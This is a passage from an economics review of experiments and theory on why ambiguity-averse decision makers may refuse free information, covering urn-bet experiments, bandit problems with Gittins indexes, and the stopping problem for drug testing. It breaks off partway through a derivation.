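Wakker argued in 1988 that some agents should refuse free information, but economists have only recently tested whether people do so because of ambiguity. Everyday behaviour cannot show this, because people also avoid information to spare themselves anxiety or regret. Experiments with bets on coloured balls largely remove those motives. In a Heidelberg experiment, most people gave up money to avoid a bet on a ball whose colour they knew. In a Princeton experiment, most ambiguity-averse people valued a bet exactly as before after receiving information that should have made it look much worse.

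### A bonus for knowing the colour

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, offered 115 people in Heidelberg bets on two urns of 21 balls. Each urn held five green balls marked 1 and five blue balls marked 2. The other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in an undisclosed proportion.

In the first choice, the subjects did not know the colour of the ball. A "low" bet paid 10 euros if the ball was marked 1 or 2, and a "high" bet paid 10 euros if it was marked 3 or 4. Either bet paid 4 euros otherwise. The probability of winning 10 euros was known to be exactly 10/21 for the low bet and 11/21 for the high bet.

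The second choice concerned a ball from the other urn. The experimenters had already announced its colour but kept its number hidden, and both bets now paid 0.50 euro more, win or lose. Suppose the ball was green, so that it had to be marked 1 or 3. The odds, which were known without the colour, now depended on n, the unknown number of green balls marked 3. The low bet won with probability 5/(5 + n), which could be anything from 5/16 to 1, and the high bet's chance could be anything from 0 to 11/16.

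Finally, the subjects chose between the two bets they had picked. Taking the one without the colour meant giving up the bonus. A Bayesian whose prior treats the colours alike would keep the bonus. She expects n to be 5.5, so after seeing green she gives the high bet a chance of 5.5/10.5, which is again 11/21. Since seeing the colour doesn't change her chance of winning, the bonus makes the bet with the colour better.

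Kops and Pasichnichenko also work out what a maxmin agent would do after updating prior by prior. Count the 10 euro prize as 1 and the 4 euro prize as 0, and suppose the agent thinks that n lies within ε of 5.5. Without the colour, its best choice is the high bet, which scores 11/21 under every prior. After a green ball, the worst case for the low bet is a large n and the worst case for the high bet is a small one, so the scores are

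low bet: 5/(10.5 + ε)
high bet: (5.5 − ε)/(10.5 − ε).

A blue ball leads to the same two scores by symmetry. The value of learning the colour is the larger score minus 11/21, which is negative whenever ε is above zero. If the agent thinks there are between four and seven green 3s, then ε = 1.5 and the high bet scores 4/9. The prizes are 6 euros apart, so a risk-neutral agent would need a bonus of 6 × (11/21 − 4/9), or 0.48 euro, to make up for this loss. The same formulas give the other rows below.

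| Green 3s thought possible | Low bet, colour known | High bet, colour known | Bonus needed (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.14 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.417 | 0.444 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.385 | 0.375 | 0.84 |
| 0 to 11 | 0.313 | 0 | 1.27 |

The bonus was 0.50 euro, so an agent who considers four to seven balls possible would just accept it, while one who considers three to eight possible would turn it down.

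Of the 115 subjects, 71 (61.7 per cent) turned it down. To see whether ambiguity aversion was responsible, Kops and Pasichnichenko gave everyone two further choices. One was between a bet on number 1, with a known 5/21 chance of winning, and a bet on number 3, with an unknown chance. The other was between a bet on "3 or 4", with a known 11/21 chance, and a bet on "1 or 4", with an unknown chance. They classed subjects as ambiguity averse if they chose the known odds both times, ambiguity seeking if they chose the unknown odds both times, and neutral otherwise.

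| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Gave up the bonus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 | 76.9% |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 | 54.4% |
| Seeking | 8 | 4 | 50.0% |

Ambiguity-averse subjects were more likely to avoid the information. They made up 42.3 per cent of those who gave up the bonus and 20.5 per cent of those who took it (p = 0.012). Subjects also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 5. Between the first choice and the second, the ratings fell by 1.14 points among those who avoided the information and by 0.41 among the rest. One would expect this if knowing the colour made the bets feel less certain.

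The 37 ambiguity-neutral subjects who gave up the bonus are harder to explain. Neutral subjects should behave like the Bayesian and take the extra half euro. Two choices are a coarse measure of a subject's attitude, so some of the 37 may have been averse. But misclassification could explain all 37 only if it affected nearly as many people as were classed as averse. Very mild aversion would not explain their choices either, since an agent who considers only five or six balls possible would give up at most 0.14 euro.

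Many subjects may also have chosen more or less at random, since 37 out of 68 (54.4 per cent) is close to what tossing a coin would produce. Kops and Pasichnichenko argue against random choice because avoidance is correlated with ambiguity aversion. That rules out everyone choosing at random, but many subjects could still have done so. The gap between 76.9 per cent and 54.4 per cent is therefore safer evidence for an effect of ambiguity aversion than the headline figure of 61.7 per cent, which probably overstates the effect.

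Under the maxmin calculation with a range of three to eight, the high bet is better before the colour is known and the low bet is better afterwards, so an agent that refuses the bonus should also switch bets. Only 28 of the 71 subjects who refused the bonus switched in either direction, a share not significantly higher than among those who accepted it. Refusing without switching fits the calculation only if ε lies between about 1.56 and 2.29. Most of the subjects who refused therefore either had beliefs in that narrow range or followed some other rule.

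These figures come from the working paper. In the journal version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023) again find that avoidance is associated with ambiguity aversion. They attribute it to information that makes hedging impossible. Before the colour is known, the chance of winning a bet on "3 or 4" does not depend on how many of the eleven balls are 3s, because the rest are 4s. Learning the colour rules out one of the two numbers, which removes this protection. They also report that their results cannot be explained by a dislike of complexity or by information of doubtful reliability, the subject of the Princeton experiment.

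### Messages that may be false

In *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed the answers of 89, excluding two who repeatedly chose plainly worse options. The subjects put a value on a bet that paid 20 dollars if a ball drawn from an urn was the colour they had picked. The urn held 50 balls of each of two colours, so the odds were even.

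A computer then drew the ball and displayed a message naming its colour. The message was correct if a chip drawn from a bag was one colour, and wrong if it was the other. The bag held 100 chips in these two colours, mixed in an unknown proportion.

Suppose a subject thinks the chance that a message is true is between 0.2 and 0.8. Red and blue were equally likely before the message, so after the message "red" the probability of red equals the chance that the message is true. The probabilities of red and blue therefore both range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the worst-case chance of winning is 0.2 whichever colour the subject picks. The same holds after the message "blue". This is dilation, as in the bet with two urns. A maxmin agent with linear utility values the bet at 10 dollars before the message and 4 dollars after it. An ambiguity-seeking agent that values the bet by its best case raises its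 valuation to 16 dollars.

Maximum-likelihood updating, the other common rule, gives the same result here as prior-by-prior updating. It keeps only the priors that made the observed message most probable. Every prior in this problem gives each message a probability of one half, so the rule keeps them all.

Shishkin and Ortoleva asked subjects what sure amount of money they considered as good as the bet, both with and without a message. They also measured the value of information directly, by having subjects choose between no message and a message that came with an increase or decrease of up to 5 dollars in the prize. To measure attitudes to ambiguity, they compared each subject's valuation of the even bet with their valuation of a bet on an urn of unknown composition.

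| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Valuation unchanged | Valuation fell | Valuation rose | Negative value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 57% | 31% | 11% | 37% |
| Neutral | 37 | 68% | 3% | 30% | 43% |
| Seeking | 17 | 29% | 12% | 59% | 18% |

More than half of the ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuation at all, and valuations in this group fell by an average of $0.56. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 is only an illustration, and the subjects' own answers give a better benchmark. The median ambiguity-averse subject valued the bet on the unknown urn $2.50 below the even bet. If that subject viewed the bag of chips the same way as the unknown urn, a message should have lowered the subject's valuation by about $2.50 as well.

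The direct measure also shows much less aversion to the message than the theory predicts. An agent that thinks a message might be true only 20 per cent of the time should refuse it even with the largest supplement, because the bet would then have a worst-case value of 0.2 × 25 = 5 dollars, compared with 10 dollars without the message. The ambiguity-averse subjects asked for an average supplement of only 0.23 dollars, and just over half of them gave the message neither positive nor negative value.

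Roughly a third of this group lowered their valuation, as predicted. Among subjects who answered the questions about the even urn first, 39 per cent lowered it and 52 per cent left it unchanged. But more strongly averse subjects were no more likely to change their valuation. A simple regression links the size of the fall to the degree of aversion, but the link disappears when two subjects who valued an even chance of 20 dollars at 18.50 are excluded. As in Heidelberg, many ambiguity-neutral subjects also avoided the information, which the theory does not explain. At Princeton they did so slightly more often than the averse subjects.

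When the ball came from an urn of unknown composition, 34 per cent of the ambiguity-averse subjects raised their valuation after a message and 17 per cent lowered it. This is consistent with standard theory, because uncertainty about the urn and uncertainty about the message can offset each other. Suppose a subject thinks that either 30 per cent of the balls are red and messages are true 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent are red and messages are true 30 per cent of the time. After the message "red", the probability of red is one half in both cases, so the message removes the ambiguity.

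The published version, *Ambiguous information and dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2023), has the same main result. With an even urn, ambiguity-averse people do not change their valuations, while ambiguity-seeking people raise theirs substantially.

### What could reconcile the two results

Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may decide whether to process a message before they update on it. The ambiguity-averse subjects seem to have disregarded messages that could only make the bet look worse, but many reacted when the urn was ambiguous and a message might help. They had seen the messages, because they had to click on the colour named. This first decision is unnecessary under expected utility theory, but it could be quite sensible under ambiguity.

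The subjects may instead have followed a different updating rule. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, an agent sticks to the plan that looked best before the message arrived. A cautious agent plans to bet on the same colour whatever the message. That bet wins half the time however many chips of each colour are in the bag, so the agent still values it at 10 dollars. An ambiguity-seeking agent plans to bet according to the message and values the bet more highly. Both predictions match the data. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer designed another rule, proxy updating, so that the possible messages cannot all be bad news, but their formula does not cover this experiment.

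However, neither idea fits the Heidelberg results. A subject who could ignore the colour, or who kept to the plan of making the high bet, would have had the same 11/21 chance of winning and an extra half euro, but three quarters of the ambiguity-averse subjects turned that down. The ability to ignore messages also doesn't explain why 37 per cent at Princeton gave the messages a negative value, unless those people doubted that they could ignore them.

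People may also react differently to unclear signals than to clear signals about unclear odds. In the Heidelberg experiment, the colour definitely ruled out two of the four numbers, so a subject could hardly avoid working out new odds. A message that may be true or false, with no indication of which is more likely, is easy to dismiss as uninformative. This explanation seems the most promising, since Kops and Pasichnichenko could not reproduce their results with information of doubtful reliability. It is a problem for models in which only the resulting range of probabilities matters, because both designs turn known odds into a range.

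Other experiments confirm that unclear signals themselves affect how people respond to information, although none of them tests dilation. Epstein and Halevy (2024), in *Hard-to-interpret signals*, used signals that were always informative, but subjects did not know how informative. They found that this made people depart further from Bayes' rule. Liang (2019) found that people react too little to uncertain information, particularly when the news is good. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found that reactions to messages of unknown reliability vary with people's attitude to ambiguity.

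Part of the difference may come from how the two experiments collected answers. The Heidelberg subjects had to choose one of two bets, so a careless or confused subject would avoid the information about half the time. The Princeton subjects stated a value twice, and a subject who wanted to save effort could repeat the same number, which counts as no reaction. Such answers would therefore raise measured avoidance in Heidelberg and lower the measured response at Princeton.

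Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, used clear signals but measured valuations, as the Princeton experiment did. They asked 66 students in Japan to value a bet on an urn of unknown composition, and then to value it again supposing that one ball had been drawn and put back. In a follow-up with 41 subjects, they built the urn in front of everyone and actually drew the balls. In the model they used, ambiguity-averse people should lower their valuation after a draw of either colour, and ambiguity-seeking people should raise it. Instead, the lower a subject's valuation of the unknown urn compared with an evenly split one, the more it tended to rise after a draw.

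This is weak evidence against dilation, because the same valuation of the unknown urn is used to measure both ambiguity aversion and the later change in valuation. A subject who happens to state too low a figure will look ambiguity averse and will also appear to raise the valuation afterwards. Wada and Kato's follow-up suggests that this is a problem, because ambiguity aversion was unrelated to the change between the first draw and the second, when the two measures had no answer in common. However, the urn in the follow-up was not very ambiguous, since the subjects saw it being filled from a random selection of bags and could have calculated the odds.

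The follow-up included a more direct question. After the first draw, one of the 41 subjects said that seeing the colour had made prediction harder, and after the second draw nine did. Wada and Kato take this as an indirect sign of dilation. More subjects, 16 after the first draw and 12 after the second, thought the opposite colour had become more likely, although draws with replacement from an urn of unknown composition give no reason to think so.

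### Sources of information that are only partly understood

*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) allows an agent to have separate attitudes to doubt about signals and doubt about outcomes. It describes partial knowledge by giving weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. In the Heidelberg urn, "green 1" and "blue 2" each get a weight of 5/21, and the pair "green 3 or blue 4" gets 11/21 as a whole.

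Where the agent knows only that a bet will either win (worth 1) or lose (worth 0), the theory values it at

ū = φ⁻¹(½φ(0) + ½φ(1)).

An ambiguity-neutral agent has ū = ½, and a more averse one has a lower ū. A second function, ψ, similarly represents the agent's attitude to uncertainty about which signal will arrive. The value of a source is a weighted average of the agent's expected payoffs after each signal, with ψ applied wherever the weights do not specify which signal will arrive.

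Eichberger and Pasichnichenko describe an agent who must guess which of two equally likely urns is the true urn. Urn I holds six green balls, three blue and one of unknown colour, and urn II holds two green, five blue and three of unknown colour. Without further information, a guess is worth 0.5. The agent can first see a ball drawn from the true urn. If the ball is green, a cautious updating rule gives urn I a weight of 6/11 and urn II a weight of 2/9, and the remaining 23/99 is not divided between them. A guess is then worth about 0.6 to an agent with ū = ¼. It is worth roughly the same after a blue ball, so seeing a ball is worth about 0.1.

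If we add ten balls whose colour and urn are both unknown to the agent, one third of the weight is undivided before the look and about 0.6 is undivided after it, whichever colour appears. With a linear ψ, an agent whose ū is below about 0.22 does better to refuse the look, even though it would have welcomed the same look in the original example.

They also prove a version of Blackwell's theorem for a linear ψ. One source is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem exactly when the beliefs it produces can be averaged to give those produced by the other, with weights that match the probabilities of the signals. As with the sets of priors in Lim, the later beliefs have to average back to the earlier ones. Looking at the ball fails this test when compared with not looking. In the original example, no weight is undivided before the look, but some is undivided after either colour,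 and averaging can't remove it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a negative value for the look.

Applying the theory to the two experiments gives mixed results. In both, the two possible signals leave the agent equally well off, so the theory's predictions depend on ū and not on ψ. Having two separate attitudes therefore does not explain why the Heidelberg and Princeton subjects behaved differently. Under the cautious updating rule, a message at Princeton lowers the value of the bet from 10 dollars to 20ū for every ambiguity-averse agent, but most of the ambiguity-averse subjects showed no such drop.

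Under the same rule, the low bet in the Heidelberg urn is worth 5/16 + 11ū/16 after either colour, and the best bet without the colour is worth 11/21. A risk-neutral agent would give up the half-euro bonus to avoid learning the colour if its ū were below about 0.19, so the theory can explain why strongly averse subjects did so. For an ambiguity-neutral agent, the low bet is worth 0.66 once it knows the colour, compared with 0.52 for the best bet without it. Such an agent should want to know the colour even without a bonus, so the 37 neutral subjects who paid to avoid it are harder to explain under this rule than under expected utility.

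## Trying an untested slot machine

In the Heidelberg and Princeton experiments, the experimenters supplied the information and the subjects only had to decide how to use it. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can find out what a machine pays only by playing it. This is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In each round the player chooses one machine, receives its payoff and learns only about that machine. The University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* gives two examples: a shopper who can buy a favourite orange juice or try a new brand, and an oil company that can keep testing one tract of land or move its equipment to another. The problem dates from the Second World War. Cohen, in *Uncertain Bandits*, quotes Peter Whittle's story that it exhausted many Allied analysts.

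Take a player with two machines and ten rounds. The known machine pays 0.5 in every round. The new one is either good, and pays 0.9 in every round, or bad, and pays 0.1 in every round, and one pull reveals which. Let p be the probability that it is good. A player who never tries the new machine collects 5. A player who tries it in the first round and then keeps to the better machine collects 9 if it is good and 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6 if it is bad, so the expected total is

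9p + 4.6(1 − p) = 4.6 + 4.4p.

A Bayesian with p = 0.5 expects 6.8 from this plan and tries the new machine. A maxmin agent whose priors give p every value from 0.08 to 0.92 scores the plan by its lowest expected value, 4.6 + 4.4 × 0.08 = 4.952. That is just under 5, so the agent refuses to try the new machine.

Over T rounds, trying the machine yields 0.9T if it is good and 0.5T − 0.4 if it is bad, while never trying it yields 0.5T. If p is the probability that the machine is good, trying is better when 0.4(T + 1)p > 0.4, or p > 1/(T + 1). A maxmin agent therefore tries the machine only if the lowest p in its set exceeds 1/(T + 1), which is about 0.09 for ten rounds.

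### The Gittins index

A player with many machines would seem to need a plan for every possible history of all of them. In 1974 Gittins and Jones showed that there is a much simpler solution if the machines are independent, a machine stays as it is while nobody plays it, and the player discounts later payoffs at a constant rate. The player can work out one number for each machine separately, and should always play the machine with the highest number. This number is the Gittins index. It is the sure payment per round that would make the player indifferent between taking that payment for ever and playing the machine with the right to switch to the payment at any time. It also equals

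the maximum, over all rules for when to stop, of (expected discounted payoffs before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted number of pulls before stopping).

With one uncertain option and one sure one, the theorem reduces to the rule in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), under which the agent experiments if the index exceeds the sure payoff and otherwise avoids the uncertain option.

A discount factor of 0.9 gives the first round a weight of 1 and all later rounds together a weight of 9, so the totals for ten rounds carry over exactly. The best stopping rule for the new machine is to leave after a bad first pull and otherwise to stay for ever. Its index is therefore

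(0.1(1 − p) + 9p) ÷ ((1 − p) + 10p).

For the Bayesian with p = 0.5, the index is 4.55/5.5, or about 0.83. A single pull pays 0.5 on average, and the other 0.33 comes from the chance of finding a machine worth keeping. For the maxmin agent, the index is lowest at p = 0.08, where it is about 0.47. This is below 0.5, which is consistent with the agent's refusal to try the machine.

An expected utility maximiser's index for the new machine rises as the player becomes more patient. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayesian's index is 0.89, almost what the machine pays if it is good. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves a similar result for machines with normally distributed payoffs. For a patient player with discount factor γ, the index is close to the γ-quantile of the player's beliefs about the machine's average payoff. When γ is 0.99,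 the player values the machine at roughly the 99th percentile of what its average might be, whereas a maxmin agent bases its valuation on the low end of that range.

### A refusal that confirms itself

The maxmin agent now plays the known machine and receives 0.5. It would have received 0.5 whether the new machine was good or bad, so updating every prior in its set by Bayes' rule leaves the range for p at 0.08 to 0.92. In the second round, with nine rounds left, the threshold for trying the new machine rises to 1/10, and by the last round it is 1/2. The agent therefore never tries the new machine and never gets evidence that could change this range. With constant discounting the threshold doesn't rise, but the agent faces the same choice in every round and still never tries the new machine.

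A Bayesian who gives the machine a probability below 1/11 of being good would also refuse forever, so an agent's beliefs can stop it from getting evidence that might change them even without model uncertainty. But the Bayesian has to be fairly sure that the machine is bad, while the maxmin agent refuses even though some of its priors give a probability of 0.92 that the machine is good. If the maxmin agent were instead offered a machine that is good exactly when this one is bad, it would refuse that too, since the lowest probability that the machine is good is again 0.08. A Bayesian pessimistic enough to refuse the first machine would be eager to try the second.

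Unlike the agent that paid not to learn which urn somebody had drawn from, this agent does not fear its later choices. One pull reveals which machine is better, so no dilation occurs and the agent would follow its plan after the pull. Committing in advance would not help, because the plan "try once, then keep the better machine" scores 4.952 even before the pull.

More rounds may change the agent's decision. With twelve rounds, the threshold is 1/13, or about 0.077, and the same agent tries the machine. But if its set of priors includes certainty that the machine is bad, the lowest p is zero and the agent refuses however many rounds there are, because in the worst case it would lose 0.4 on the first pull and gain nothing afterwards. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the lowest p in the set is 0.08 or zero, and it may be hard to say why an agent that knows nothing about a machine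 should have one set rather than the other.

### Wanting the answer but not the test

Suppose someone who knows the new machine offers to tell the agent, before the first round, whether it is good. An informed agent collects 9 if the machine is good and 5 if it is bad, so it expects 5 + 4p, where p is the probability that the machine is good. For the maxmin agent, the lowest value of this is 5.32. Without the answer it refuses to try the machine and gets 5, so it would pay up to 0.32 for the answer. The Bayesian agent expects 7 with the answer and 6.8 without it, so it would pay only up to 0.2. It can find out by playing, so the answer only saves it from a possible bad pull.

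The maxmin agent refuses to test the machine, yet it would pay more for the information than the agent that does test it. Under its worst prior, knowing the truth brings a gain of 4 with probability 0.08, so it would pay an informant up to 0.32. A test pull costs 0.4 with probability 0.92, or 0.368 on average, which is more than the information is worth. The difference is small, so a subsidy of 0.05 for the first pull would make this agent explore.

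In *Ambiguity and the value of information*, Snow (2010) proves a more general result for a model close to the smooth criterion. Information that resolves ambiguity is more valuable when there is more ambiguity and when the agent is more averse to it. Intuitively, aversion lowers the score of an uninformed choice whose expected utility differs from model to model, but it has no such effect once the agent knows which model is true, so the gap between informed and uninformed choice widens.

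In this example, the intuition holds only as long as the agent is willing to play the new machine. The table shows agents with increasingly wide ranges for p, all centred on one half.

| Range for p | Score for trying | Choice | Most it would pay for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 6.80 | tries | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.48 | tries | 0.32 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 5.04 | tries | 0.36 |
| 0.08 to 0.92 | 4.95 | refuses | 0.32 |
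| 0.04 to 0.96 | 4.78 | refuses | 0.16 |
| 0 to 1 | 4.60 | refuses | 0 |

At first, a wider range of priors makes the answer more valuable, because trying the machine looks worse and the answer would spare the agent from having to try it. Once the range is wide enough that an uninformed agent chooses the known machine, its score without the answer stays at 5. Widening the range further only lowers the chance of good news under the worst prior, so the answer becomes less valuable. An agent with the widest range is so cautious that it neither tries the untested machine to learn about it nor pays for the answer.

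### Do people behave like this?

Anderson (2012) tested the prediction that ambiguity-averse people undervalue information they can gain by playing but overvalue the same information when they can buy it. For each of six two-armed bandits, the experiment elicited subjects' Gittins indexes and the amounts they would pay to learn an arm's true average payoff. In the demonstration versions, each pull either pays or does not, and the computer draws each arm's chance of paying from a beta distribution. The Gittins indexes were significantly lower than optimal, and the amounts subjects would pay for information were significantly higher.

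People who cared too little about later rounds would also explore too little, but they would have no obvious reason to overpay for knowledge that they could use only in those rounds. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001) had examined several such explanations in three experiments. In the first, subjects explored less than they should have even though exploring cost nothing extra and the arms were equally risky. The second tested hyperbolic discounting, an excessive pull towards immediate rewards, and found that subjects' bias towards the present changed over time, which the theory does not allow. The third produced the same combination of low indexes and high payments. Anderson concluded that this combination could not be explained by hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion, or random errors that become rarer as they become more costly.

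One feature of the third experiment fits ambiguity aversion poorly. Ambiguity-averse subjects dislike spread in the distribution from which the averages are drawn, so a wider spread should produce larger errors. But the errors varied only with the number of rounds and did not respond to small changes in the mean or the variance. This suggests that subjects were using shortcuts on a planning problem they found hard. Anderson thought that ambiguity aversion and shortcuts probably both contributed to the errors.

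A simple shortcut could produce the whole pattern without any aversion to ambiguity. A player with p = 0.5 might overlook that playing the new machine is a way of learning about it. She would then expect either machine to bring 5 over ten rounds, so she would give the new machine an index of 0.5 instead of 0.83. She would also believe she had no other way of finding out, so she would pay up to 2 for the answer, ten times what the Bayesian would pay.

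There is good evidence that people overlook this. *Shunning uncertainty* (Trautmann and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports an experiment with 99 students at Tilburg University. The students could bet on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag with five red and five black chips, or from a bag of ten that they had filled themselves, blindfolded, from a box with equal numbers of each colour. A correct guess won 10 euros. With a single draw, both bags gave the same chance of winning, and 7 of 31 students (23 per cent) chose the unknown one.

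Other students had to choose one bag for two draws, with the first chip going back before the second draw. The unknown bag now had a higher expected total, 10.45 euros instead of 10, because someone who bet the second time on the colour just drawn would win that bet with probability 0.545. In another version the bags held four chips each, so one draw revealed more, and the unknown bag's expected total was 11.20 euros. Only 23 of the 68 students in the two versions (34 per cent) chose the unknown bag, and nine of those 23 then bet against the colour they had just drawn.

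Trautmann and Zeckhauser used two sizes of bag to separate neglect of learning from dislike of uncertainty. If students understood the benefit of learning but their dislike of uncertainty outweighed it, the four-chip bag should have tempted them more than the other size did. Fewer students chose it, 29 per cent against 39 per cent for the other size, though the difference was well within chance. The samples are small, but neglect looks like at least as good an explanation of the low Gittins indexes as ambiguity aversion. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations in Anderson's design by reminding subjects that they will learn from playing and checking whether the indexes rise and the payments fall.

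### Doubt that experience does not remove

One pull of the slot machine removes all doubt, but *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies a case where learning is gradual and some doubt always remains. A decision maker divides her time between a safe project with a return of r and a new one whose average return is either high (θ_H) or low (θ_L). She has a single probability p that it is high and updates it as she watches the results. The results contain random noise of size σ, and she does not trust the distribution of that noise. She has multiplier preferences, so she imagines an opponent who may shift the noise against her at a penalty governed by a parameter α. A small α makes the penalty small and represents strong aversion.

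The opponent's best shift lowers the score of the new project by σ²δ/(2α) per unit of time, where δ is the decision maker's discount rate. Pourbabaee calls this the ambiguity cost. It does not depend on p, so it is the same on the first day as after years of good results. The decision maker chooses like an ambiguity-neutral person who pays a constant fee for using the new project.

Someone with no interest in learning would choose the new project when its expected return, less this fee, exceeds r. That happens when p is above

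η = (r − θ_L + σ²δ/(2α)) ÷ (θ_H − θ_L).

If η is 1 or more, she never chooses the new project, even when she is sure that its return is high. Otherwise she explores until p falls to

p̄ = (λ − 1)η ÷ (λ − η), where λ = ½(1 + √(1 + 8δσ²/(θ_H − θ_L)²)).

Since η is below 1, the cut-off p̄ is always lower than η, and she accepts the difference for the sake of learning. Greater ambiguity aversion raises η and therefore the cut-off.

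Pourbabaee then adds an expert who continuously reports on the new project. The reports are noisy, but the decision maker trusts her model of their noise. One might expect this help to encourage exploration, yet it always raises the cut-off. Putting the values from one of Pourbabaee's illustrations into the formulas (r = 0.2, returns of 0 or 1, δ = 0.9, σ = 0.4, noise of 0.3 in the expert's reports, and α = 0.14 for the averse case) gives these cut-offs:

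| Decision maker | No interest in learning (η) | Learning only by trying | With an expert as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity averse | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Without the expert, the decision maker can learn about the new project only by working on it, which is a reason to accept a lower return for a while. With the expert, she can collect the safe return while she waits for good news. Ambiguity aversion isn't responsible for the effect, since a neutral decision maker's cut-off also rises (first row). The decision maker is better off with the reports, even though her cut-off is higher. She would pay the most for them at moderate values of p above p̄, where she would otherwise be working on the new project without strong evidence in its favour.

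The expert also lets either decision maker return to the new project after giving it up, because the reports keep arriving. Without an expert, a decision maker who switches to the safe project learns nothing more and never returns, just like the agent at the slot machine. Suppose the new project really has the high return, she starts at p = 0.5, and the noise behaves as her worst-case model says. The probability that an unlucky run takes her down to the cut-off is then p̄/(1 − p̄), which is about 5 per cent for the neutral decision maker and 47 per cent for the averse one.

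### Several doubtful machines

*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) shows that the theorem of Gittins and Jones still holds when a maxmin agent is uncertain about every machine, provided its set of priors is suitable. Each machine has a multiple-priors index, and the agent should play the machine with the highest one. This index is never higher than the lowest ordinary index given by any prior in the set. Li gives an example in which it is strictly lower, and conditions under which the two are equal. They are equal for the slot machine, where a low p is the worst case for every plan that involves the new machine.

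An agent explores a machine less when that machine is more ambiguous, and more when the other machines are more ambiguous. Suppose the agent also becomes unsure about the familiar machine, and now thinks it pays some fixed amount between 0.4 and 0.6. The familiar machine's worst-case index is then 0.4, while the new machine's is still 0.47, so the agent now plays the new machine first, though it refused to try it before. Li suggests that ambiguity may explain why people are slow to try new technologies and products. By the same reasoning, doubts about an established product should make people quicker to try a new one.

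Calculating a separate index for each machine works only if the agent's doubts about the machines are independent. In *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, Kim and Lim let an adversary alter the reward distributions to minimise the player's total profit. They find that the adversary's best response links previously independent machines, and that playing by index is then no longer optimal. Ignoring such links can reduce what an agent collects. For example, an agent might be sure that at most one of two new machines, A and B, is bad but have no idea which. The worst case for each machine, taken alone, is that it is certain to be bad, so each has a worst-case index of 0.1. An agent that follows the indexes therefore stays with the known machine and collects 5. If it tried A and moved to B when A turned out bad, it would be certain of at least 0.1 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.2.

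In *Schedules and Prioritization*, Chen and Urgun (2026) avoid the problem by evaluating each project separately before the projects compete for time. They argue that this is often realistic, because a household repair and a piece of work may compete for the same afternoon without sharing any uncertainty. To obtain an index, they also assume that two equally good ways of starting a project remain equally good when the same continuation follows both. In effect, adding a sure amount to every possible future must raise the project's score by exactly that amount. The maxmin rule meets this requirement, since adding 1 to every outcome adds 1 to the worst. The smooth criterion generally does not, although it does with the exponential φ used to score the urn bet in the first section.

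Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, define a robust Gittins index for a broad class of cautious criteria and prove that following it is optimal for independent machines. They have to relax the usual meaning of "optimal", because a policy built from separate indexes need not satisfy the robust Bellman equation, the recursion that picks out the best worst-case plan for all the machines together. Their motivation, given in the 2019 version of the paper, is that the Gittins index favours machines the player knows little about, while theories of cautious choice penalise them, and a robust index has to do both. The maxmin agent's index for the new slot machine, 0.47, lies between the worst-case average of a single pull, 0.16, and the Bayesian's index, 0.83. It is higher than 0.16 because even under the worst prior the pull might reveal a machine worth keeping.

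## Deciding when to stop testing a drug

The maxmin agent at the slot machine learned too little, because it judged the first try by the lowest probability that the machine was good. The same rule can make an agent collect too much information. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, study a decision maker who pays for information until she takes an irreversible action. One of their examples is a biotechnology firm that tests a new drug before adopting or abandoning it. Economists call this the Wald problem, after Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied when to stop sampling.

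### One prior and two thresholds

The drug either works or does not. Testing costs c per year. If the drug works, a breakthrough that proves it arrives at an average rate of λ per year. If the drug does not work, no breakthrough ever comes, so every month without one counts against the drug. A firm that gives the drug a probability p of working updates it, as long as nothing happens, according to

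dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

Equivalently, the odds p/(1 − p) shrink by a factor of e^(−λ) each year.

For a numerical example, let λ = 1 and c = 10. Adopting a drug that works or abandoning one that does not is worth 100, and either mistake is worth 0. A short time dt of further testing costs 10dt. With probability p × dt it brings a breakthrough, which saves the firm from abandoning a working drug and so gains it 100. A Bayesian firm therefore abandons the drug once p has fallen to 0.1. Using the general formula that Auster and colleagues derive, testing until then is worth

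V(p) = 90 − 10(1 − p) ln(9p/(1 − p)).

Adopting the drug at once is worth 100p, which exceeds V(p) when p is above about 0.84. The Bayesian firm therefore adopts the drug above 0.84, abandons it below 0.1 and tests it in between. Starting from p = 0.5, it abandons the drug after 2.20 years without a breakthrough. V(p) is lowest, at 79.0, when p is about 0.48. A firm with a higher p can expect a breakthrough sooner, and one with a lower p will abandon the drug sooner.

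### The worst case changes sides

Now suppose the firm has a range of priors, follows the maxmin rule and updates prior by prior. A plan to test for at most T more years and then abandon the drug is worth

90(1 − e^(−T)) if the drug works,
100 − 10T if it does not.

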